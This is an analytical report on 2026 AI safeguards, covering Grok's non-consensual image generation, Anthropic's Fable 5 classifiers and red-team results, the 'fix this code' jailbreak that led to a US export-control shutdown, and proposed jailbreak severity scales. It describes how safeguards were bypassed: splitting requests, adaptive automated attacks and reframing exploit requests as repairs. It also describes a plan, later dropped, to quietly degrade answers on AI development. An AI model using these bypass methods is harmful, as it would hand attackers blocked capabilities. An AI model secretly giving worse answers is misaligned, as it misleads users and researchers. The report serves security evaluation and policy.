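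The Reuters reporters did find that the public @Grok account had stopped producing the earlier flood of images. Wired's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* similarly found that some of the measures worked on X, while the separate app and website still made such pictures. Even on X, the improvement may have been inconsistent. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* summarises a test by the news site MediaNama in which @Grok still undressed women for some paying accounts, but it does not give the number of attempts.

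Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a later test in which a reporter uploaded photographs of himself and Grok put him in bikinis and fetish gear for free, through the app, the Grok tab on X and the website. The website did not require an account, so even if payment details made @Grok's users traceable, a person could use the website without giving a name or card to trace.

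xAI did not address Reuters' detailed questions and repeatedly sent the reply "Legacy Media Lies".

### What regulators have concluded

The companies gave regulators fuller answers. They told the Canadian commissioner that they had never intended Grok to make sexualised deepfakes, that such material had no place on their platforms, and that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. In a June 2026 report, the commissioner rejected the last point, saying that the companies had built, hosted and offered the tool as a business. The commissioner also found that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law and could have offered image editing with robust safeguards from the start at a comparable cost, and criticised them for taking more than ten days to restrict the tool after learning of the problem on 28 December.

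The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend the image model until they could show that their safeguards were sufficient. The companies declined, but agreed to quarterly reports and to yearly independent audits that include statistics on how well the safeguards work. The commissioner acknowledged that the companies now had several layers of safeguards, but found that they had not shown these to be effective, and left the complaint unresolved. The office cannot impose fines or compel changes (The American Bazaar, 2026).

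Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later it called the new restrictions "a welcome development" but said the investigation would continue, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X* records that in February Ofcom decided xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in the case. The investigation therefore covers X, where testers saw the most improvement, but not the company behind the separate app, where they saw the least. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, narrows the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom has not issued even a provisional finding. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide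 revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The case was still undecided in early December, when Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One had classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

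Since 2 December 2026, a more specific EU rule has barred providers from putting an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against creating non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. Because the rule aims to prevent these images from being created, a subscription requirement alone would be hard to defend as a sufficient safeguard. The Commission has yet to settle how the ban applies in practice, and its draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027 (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*).

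## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model under two sets of restrictions

xAI and X published few figures from which an outsider could work out what their restrictions on Grok had achieved. Anthropic's launch of 9 June 2026 is easier to judge, because Claude Fable 5, which anyone can buy, and Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, have the same parameters and differ only in their safeguards. If Mythos 5 will write a working exploit and Fable 5 won't, the safeguards must be the reason.

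Anthropic's launch post says the classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. When a classifier triggers, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, adds that software connecting directly to Fable 5 gets a refusal and a reason by default, but developers can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead. According to Financial Express' *What is Claude Fable 5?*, Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, called this fallback "the core of why we have been able to release Fable".

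### What the fallback withholds

An attacker blocked by the cyber classifiers can still use Opus 4.8, subject to that model's own safeguards. The classifiers can therefore remove at most Mythos 5's advantage over Opus 4.8, and the system card shows that this advantage varies greatly from task to task.

Mythos 5 reproduced known flaws in open-source software that testers had described to it in 83.8% of trials, and Opus 4.8 did so in 78.1%. Mythos 5 turned known Firefox crashes into working exploits in 88.4% of trials, but Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences, so it overstates what either model could do to a real user. Still, the two tests suggest that an attacker loses a great deal if a company blocks exploit-writing, but very little if it blocks only help with reproducing flaws that someone has already described.

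UK AISI also tested the unrestricted model, which completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish in six of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, and the model did not have to choose its own target. AISI judged the model capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had a foothold inside.

### Four categories and a safety margin

When Fable 5 returned after a shutdown that summer, Anthropic published the rules its cyber classifiers are meant to follow. The rules divide requests into four categories.

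| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
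| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some accidental blocks |

The accidental blocks come from the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks so that a harmful request has to be very well disguised to get through. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

Suppose a hospital's network administrator pastes in server logs and asks whether someone has broken in. The request is benign, but the logs may contain an intruder's commands, so it could resemble an attack. A probe may flag it and pass it to a second classifier, as in the system Anthropic tested in January. If the second classifier classifies the request as defensive, Fable 5 answers. If the request falls within the safety margin, Opus 4.8 answers instead, which may be good enough.

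Suppose an extortionist asks for a program that will lock a company's files until the company pays. The probe and the classifier should both flag the request as prohibited use, and it then goes to Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards. The extortionist may then split the project into pieces that look like ordinary programming. The wide margin is meant to catch some of those pieces, but it also catches requests from programmers who have honest reasons to ask for the same thing.

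Under these rules, Fable 5 should refuse a request to find and exploit a flaw in a water utility's software, even from the utility's own security staff, because the request is high-risk dual use.

The line between the two middle categories also moves, because finding a flaw is high-risk if other widely available models would miss it and low-risk if they would find it. This rule fits the definition of uplift but is awkward to apply, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it.

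### Attacks before and during the launch

Anthropic reported in its launch post that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tests. According to a note under the chart, nobody tried to evade the safeguards. The result therefore shows that the classifiers meet the minimum requirement of detecting undisguised hacking, but not how well they withstand an attacker. On a separate test of exploit-writing, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts after an average of 27 turns, so the model could evidently do some preliminary work before being flagged.

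The best-known figure from the launch is the over 1,000 hours outsiders spent looking for a universal jailbreak, in return for rewards, without finding one. According to the system card, they were attacking Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, not Fable 5 itself. They made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one of the simpler tasks. A private competition on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, none successful. Real attackers can fully automate their attacks and rewind a conversation after a block, but participants in both competitions could not.

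An unnamed partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 published jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them. Because the attacks were static, the test shows that someone who copies a known trick from the internet is likely to fail. This protection is useful because such people are probably the largest group of attackers.

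Anthropic also built an adaptive automated attacker, which had up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete a short hacking task and could start again or go back whenever a classifier blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. This is the best evidence in the launch material that the new safeguards are stronger than the old ones, because the same attacker was used against all three models. Anthropic considers the 5% unimportant because some of the tasks were simple and dual use.

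The human experts on UK AISI's red team got further. Within a few hours, they had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it so that the model sometimes carried out several steps of an attack with software tools, but they had not yet gotten it to complete long attacks reliably. The institute cautions that the time taken doesn't measure the strength of the safeguards, because the team was adapting its methods to a new kind of test.

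Other testers mostly attacked the protected version of Opus 4.8. After five days adapting an attack that had worked on an earlier version of the safeguards, Trajectory Labs got the model to exploit a Firefox flaw. 10a Labs tried for about 20 hours to obtain ransomware and failed.

Anthropic said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They did so against long attacks, but on single questions they lasted only a few hours. How much this matters depends on the attacker. Anthropic trained the classifiers mainly on long tasks because it believes those make widespread abuse possible. That reasoning fits an unskilled extortionist, who would need the model to do most of the work, but a professional hacker stuck on one step may need only one good answer.

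None of these tests covers theft of the model's parameters. The system card acknowledges that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities, through theft or other means.

### An independent test of three models

Nicola Franco, who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran a much broader test without Anthropic's inside knowledge. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) first covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1, the September update. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to cybersecurity. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the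 answer harmful.

All three models faced two kinds of attack. In the "tree search" attack, the attacking model tried several versions of a request, kept the promising ones and revised them based on the target's replies. In the "persuasion" attack, it made only one attempt, reframing the request by, for example, appealing to authority.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, all categories | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
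| Successful attacks, cybersecurity | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Successful attacks, child safety | 10.78% | 5.15% | 5.02% |
| Attempts that received any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

In cybersecurity, which Fable 5's new classifiers cover, four of about 1,450 attacks succeeded, compared with 134 for Opus 4.8. An evaluator with no stake in the product measured this 33-fold reduction. In child safety, which the new classifiers don't cover, the attack success rate only halved.

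The last three rows show that most of Fable 5's advantage against the tree search comes from requests it never answers. It gave no answer to 44% of the attempts, probably because its classifiers blocked many of them. When it did answer, the tree search succeeded almost as often as it did with Opus 4.8. Persuasion was the only attack against which Fable 5 was clearly harder to mislead once it had begun to reply.

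The study could understate or overstate the risk. The attacks were cheap and automated, and a human expert would probably do better, as UK AISI's team did. But the judges assessed whether an answer looked harmful, not whether the code in it worked or went beyond what other tools provide. Franco checked only small samples by hand.

### What broad blocking costs legitimate users

According to Anthropic's launch post, fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. As with the earlier classifiers, they affect some users much more than others. Anthropic classifies most penetration testing as high-risk dual use and blocks it. It also prohibits some techniques, such as evading antivirus software, that it says defenders use regularly. Defenders who can't get into a programme for verified users have to do this work with a weaker model, though the classifiers also protect them from attackers.

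Some of the blocked questions were plainly harmless. The day after the launch, a reporter for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the question was redirected to Opus 4.8.

Such cases arose because Anthropic decided to block nearly all biology. Its earlier classifiers had covered only a narrow range of questions about weapons, and the company no longer thought that was enough. In one exercise, teams of biologists used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease, and two of the three teams of generalists outperformed all three teams that included specialists. A model that can make up for a lack of specialist expertise could also help a well-funded weapons programme.

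On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a more precise classifier that cut fallbacks to a weaker model on biology requests by about 85%. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. Fable 5 could now interpret laboratory results and help doctors with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

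If the new classifier still catches what it should, most of the original biology blocks protected nobody. Anthropic doesn't dispute this, and says it chose to block too much because a precise classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends that choice by arguing that the public was never going to get Mythos 5, so without the broad classifiers people would have been using Opus for everything instead of for about 5% of their sessions. This is a good argument for most customers, but the release changed little for a virologist, who would have been using Opus either way.

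Fable 5 also reduced some customers' privacy. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applies even when a customer reaches the model through another company's cloud service. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* pointed out that paying users could opt out of retention on earlier models, as regulated industries need to. Anthropic promised not to train on the data and to log every time an employee looks at it. The launch post gives no figure for how many attacks the company expects to catch by keeping the data.

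In September Anthropic announced an alternative for businesses, in which its automated monitoring runs on records that stay in the customer's own systems. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the protection as equivalent to keeping no data. By November a few customers, including Salesforce and Stripe, were trying it. If it works, much of the loss of privacy was avoidable.

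### Weaker answers without notice

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users were not supposed to notice. Anthropic planned to give worse answers when someone asked for help developing advanced language models, for instance with the systems used to train them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the company would alter the request or steer the model away from helping. Anthropic disclosed the plan on page 13 of the system card.

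The company said it was worried about speeding up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own and less well protected. The measure also served its commercial interests, since its terms already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models.

The plan angered AI researchers. Nathan Lambert called it "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics pointed out that academics could no longer trust their measurements of the model, because they couldn't tell whether a bad answer was the model's mistake or the result of Anthropic's interference. The day after the launch, Anthropic gave in and announced that these requests would go openly to Opus 4.8, like the others.

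One advantage of secrecy is that a subtly worse answer might keep attackers busy for days, whereas attackers who see a block know to try something else. But honest users whom the classifier misjudges also get the worse answer, and they can't report an error they don't know about. A visible fallback gives attackers more information, but it also lets outsiders count false positives and test the safeguard.

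### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic has since relaxed the cyber safeguards twice. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, is allowed to search source code for flaws but still not to write exploits for them. The June tests give some support for this limit, because Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits but only slightly better at reproducing flaws from a description. Allowing the searches still helps some attackers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, at one security firm, every other leading model the firm tried had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws found by the latest Mythos.

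ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports the company's figure of 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, which the company attributes partly to now allowing searches for flaws. The figure so combines the effects of a more accurate classifier and a more permissive rule. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the company widened the safety margin for the requests it still blocks, because the new model is better at hacking.

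That margin continued to disadvantage programmers. The software developer paddo (2026) noted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a test of general programming work unrelated to hacking, and that Anthropic's footnote attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards. paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the weaker fallback model, so the attackers got something harmful but not the capabilities that the safeguards exist to protect.

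Anthropic also changed how it described the results. In June it said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. In September it said it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Critical is the highest of five levels on a scale Anthropic drafted itself, so the September statement would still be true if someone had found a jailbreak one level down, which could still be serious.

Outside cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 seems to be easier to misuse than Fable 5. In Franco's tests, the persuasion attack succeeded in 0.42% of all attempts on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model for the later tests, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The direction is more credible, because Anthropic's own tests found that the underlying model gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. It appears that the model's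 own refusals weakened while the cyber classifiers remained largely effective.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again presents one model under two names. According to Help Net Security, early testing of Fable 5.2 recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Fewer blocks could mean that the classifiers have become more accurate or that the company has narrowed its safety margin. Someone would have to run the same adaptive attacks on both versions to distinguish these explanations.

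For the November release, Anthropic also used a different kind of restriction, limiting during training how much the model improved at certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing new language model architectures. The company says the model performs at roughly the level of Opus 5.5 on these skills. Since the limit is in the model itself, it applies to both Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, and a jailbreak can't unlock a skill the model never acquired. Anthropic says general programming ability didn't suffer. It has not done the same for hacking or biology, where its verified customers pay for the skills it would have to remove.

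## The Fable 5 shutdown and how to rate a jailbreak

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government forced it off the market over a reported jailbreak. The industry had no agreed standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about the severity of this one. Anthropic drafted a standard within weeks, and an industry body published another in November.

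### From the order to the return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and runs its models for cloud customers, soon found a way to bypass some of the safeguards. The blog post *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (mjtsai, 2026) collects early coverage, including a Wall Street Journal report that the government acted after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

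On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, threatened criminal and civil penalties, and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown identifies Lutnick's message as an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs an export licence. The firm calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

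The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let more than 100 US agencies and companies use Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

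### "Fix this code"

The fullest public description of Amazon's finding comes from Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how companies handle reports of software flaws. Anthropic had asked her to review Amazon's paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the repairs.

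A script that tests a repair usually has to trigger the original flaw, so it can be close to an exploit. Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Under Anthropic's rules, fixing an already identified flaw is benign and writing exploits is high-risk. But a model asked to fix code whose flaws nobody has pointed out must find them first, so a harmless request can produce information that the safeguards are supposed to withhold.

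Anthropic gave the same material to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave an attacker nothing new.

It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the examples contained flaws that many models can find and so couldn't have revealed an ability unique to Mythos. To test the technique, someone would have to make the same request about code with flaws that Opus 4.8 misses, and see whether Fable 5 finds as many of them as Mythos 5 does. If it did, the technique would be serious despite the trivial examples.

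### The government's case and Anthropic's

David Sacks, until recently the White House AI czar, made the government's case in a post that mjtsai quotes. He argued that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, Anthropic has exposed Mythos to people who shouldn't have it. He added that Anthropic itself had promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon. According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

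Officials also accused Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 without waiting for the clearinghouse that could have approved it, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, which draws on Axios reporting. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said that no company can currently prevent all such jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

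Sacks is right that a breach of the safeguards could expose everything behind them. But he also wrote that Anthropic must patch any vulnerability, "big or small", and a small one may expose very little. On severity, Anthropic has published a comparison that others can repeat, while the government has offered mostly assurances. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He also confirmed the order had not gone through an interagency review.

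Most security specialists who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Over 100 experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models could find such flaws too and that defenders were losing a good tool. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether the administration's hostility towards Anthropic had influenced the decision.

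Other commentators divided the blame. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, concluded that there had been no jailbreak, but that the White House needs the power to take a model offline in an emergency and that Anthropic should have complied when asked. The technology writer Dare Obasanjo thought that export controls were reasonable if Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic says, but that banning Anthropic's foreign employees looked like retaliation. These positions are compatible, because a government may need to act before it knows how severe a jailbreak is, as long as it then finds out quickly and explains its decision.

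Amazon's jailbreak was one of several reported. 0DIN, a security firm that catalogues jailbreaks, said that eleven of its known techniques worked on Fable 5 within hours of release, and called that a minimum because the shutdown had ended its testing. Anthropic had said only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, so both statements could be true. The number of working techniques is a poor measure of danger, because eleven ways to get a mildly improper answer may matter less than one way to get a working exploit.

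### What the new classifier repaired

During the shutdown, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

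Some increase was hard to avoid, because attackers using this technique send the same kind of request as ordinary programmers. Suppose, with invented figures, that Fable 5 receives a million requests to fix code and 100 of them come from attackers. A classifier that catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly flags 2% of the others will block 99 attackers' requests and about 20,000 harmless ones, or about 200 harmless requests for each attacker's request.

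Moussouris had warned that any repair would make the model worse at defence. Moussouris argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this had happened, since defenders debug every day and most of them will never qualify for Mythos. Moussouris also suggested that a refusal can leak information. If Fable 5 stops at a particular file, a user may suspect that the file contains a flaw, although the refusal doesn't reveal what the flaw is or how to exploit it.

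The benefit is harder to identify. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws, so the repair did almost nothing to keep attackers from finding the flaws in Amazon's report. It could still keep them from finding harder flaws that Fable 5 would find and Opus 4.8 would miss, but Anthropic's published comparison doesn't cover those. Anthropic also permitted much of what the June classifier blocked two months later, when it let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws.

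Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". News coverage such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* cited Anthropic as the source of this claim. CAISI does not appear to have published its own assessment. Even if Anthropic reported the praise accurately, it applied to the old safeguards too, so it doesn't show that the repair made much difference.

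Lutnick's statements come closest to an official endorsement, but they address different questions. The announcement that lifted the controls, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cites an evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models reach people who shouldn't have them. In the earlier letter about Mythos 5, Lutnick expressed confidence in the guardrails for trusted users, which are mainly access control.

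### From one patch to the next jailbreak

The figure of over 99% comes from testing the classifier against a technique that Anthropic already knew. It shows that the company can block a known technique, which it did within 18 days while the model was offline. Anthropic had earlier shown that retraining a classifier on some jailbreaks also helps against others from the same collection, so the classifier probably stops close variants of the Amazon technique too. The figure is much weaker evidence that the classifier would stop an attacker who starts from a different idea.

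Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) observe in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers consistently find more. They add that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report what they find, so some jailbreaks may go unfixed because the company never hears about them.

Automated attacks make it easier to look for new holes. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes UK AISI's February 2026 method, which needs no access to the model's parameters. The method gradually improves an attack based on which requests the system blocks and which it lets through. A patched classifier still provides this feedback, so an attacker can begin the search again after each patch.

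*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a large automated test in July that found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 after the repair. But Anthropic and its testers had found none before the repair either, so the result supports the safeguards as a whole and can't isolate the repair's effect. To measure that effect, a team that had not seen the new classifier would have to pursue the same goal by other means against both versions and compare how much effort each required.

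### Anthropic's severity scale

On 30 June Anthropic outlined a way to grade jailbreaks, and in July it published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain measures how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools, including other AI models, already allow. The score is highest if the model's answers match the work of experts or significantly speed it up. Breadth measures how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. Ease of weaponisation measures how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily someone could obtain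 the technique.

Reviewers add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can then raise that level, for instance if the company has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain score is zero, the process ends and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used Java software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets an AI model to find the flaw, first in December 2021, when it became public, and then today.

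| Axis | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High, assuming that no other tool or model can find the flaw | Zero, because every scanner detects it |
| Breadth | Zero if the technique finds only this flaw, higher if it finds others | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | Higher if the model does most of the work | Not scored |
| Discoverability | Highest if the technique is public, zero if it took months of specialist work | Not scored |
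| Result | Sum of the scores, which reviewers may raise | CJS-0 |

Anthropic lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's level when it reveals a new, hard-to-find and critical flaw in widely deployed software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The reviewers would have had good reason to do so in 2021. Today the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating, even though the model does the same thing, because an attacker no longer needs its help.

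### The Frontier Model Forum's draft

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it as "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's proposal, though the outlet could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

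The draft scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four components. On capability gain, it scores zero if it offers nothing beyond existing tools, and three if the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards. On scope, it scores three if the same technique works on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign. On ease of deployment, it scores three if a novice can use the technique to carry out an automated attack, and zero if an expert has to steer the model throughout. On ease of discovery, it scores three if anyone can look the technique up, and zero if finding it takes special access or a lot of computing power.

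The final rating, from low to critical, combines a severity score with a likelihood score. Simply adding the component scores would sometimes mislead. A jailbreak that restores the model's full hacking ability but works on only one target, needs an expert and is very hard to find would score 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 3. A well-known trick that any novice can use, but that barely improves on existing tools, might score 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8. The Forum reduces this problem by using capability gain to limit how low or high the other scores can go, so a large gain prevents a very low rating and a small gain prevents a very high one.

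The Forum also says that when a jailbreak scores zero, the company should still handle it under its ordinary policies and the usual ratings for software flaws.

### Grading against a moving baseline

Both scales rate a jailbreak relative to whatever else is available, so the same failure gets a lower score as other models improve, even if the company fixes nothing. By contrast, the base score in CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws, describes the flaw itself and is meant to stay the same over time.

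The counterargument is that a jailbreak's rating should depend on its uplift. Blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere barely affects them, so a company with limited staff should spend its time on the jailbreaks that give attackers something new. On a fixed scale, the Log4Shell jailbreak would still count as serious long after it had stopped helping anyone.

This is a good reason for one company to use a relative scale when deciding what to fix first, but the scale can fail for the industry as a whole. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, each model has a jailbreak that unlocks the same dangerous ability, and attackers can't get that ability anywhere else. If reviewers count the other two jailbroken models as existing tools, each company's jailbreak scores zero. Yet fixing all three would take the ability away from attackers, even though fixing only one would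 achieve nothing. The Forum's approach seems to allow this reasoning, since Tom's Hardware counts models with fewer safeguards among an attacker's alternatives when explaining it. Ratings would be easier to interpret if reviewers also published the date, the models they used for comparison, and a second score for how dangerous the output is regardless of who else provides it.

Critics have reason to be wary of companies writing the scale used to judge them. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak gave no capability gain, so it would be rated CJS-0 even though the request was three words long and is now public. The scale, which Anthropic proposed just after the dispute, would therefore have settled it in Anthropic's favour. The company also supplies much of the information that determines a score, including the choice of comparison models.

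However, CNAS, which is outside the industry, published a scheme with a similar criterion on 26 June, four days before Anthropic's outline. One of the CNAS scheme's four axes measures whether a jailbreak unlocks abilities that are already available or severe harms "otherwise out of reach".

| What the axis measures | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
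| Range of requests or attacks | Breadth | Scope | Universality |
| Effort needed to use the technique | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment | No separate axis |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Length of the task it works on | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |

CNAS's "depth" axis distinguishes a jailbreak that gets one answer from one that keeps working through a long conversation or an extended task using software tools. This distinction would have been useful in June, when UK AISI's team had a jailbreak for single questions within hours and extended it to multi-step tasks within days. CNAS also continues the assessment after a low score on one axis, so an easily copied jailbreak with little uplift would still get a full review.

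The larger difference is that CAISI and the National Security Agency would rate jailbreaks under the CNAS proposal. They would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on models from across the industry and judge the severity. The government would then choose a response to match, from asking for a patch to cutting off public access. In June, this process would have required officials to repeat Anthropic's comparison with weaker models and test variants of the Amazon technique. Testing the variants could have shown whether "fix this code" unlocked anything that the weaker models could not already do.

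## OpenAI from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra: filters, refusal training and account checks

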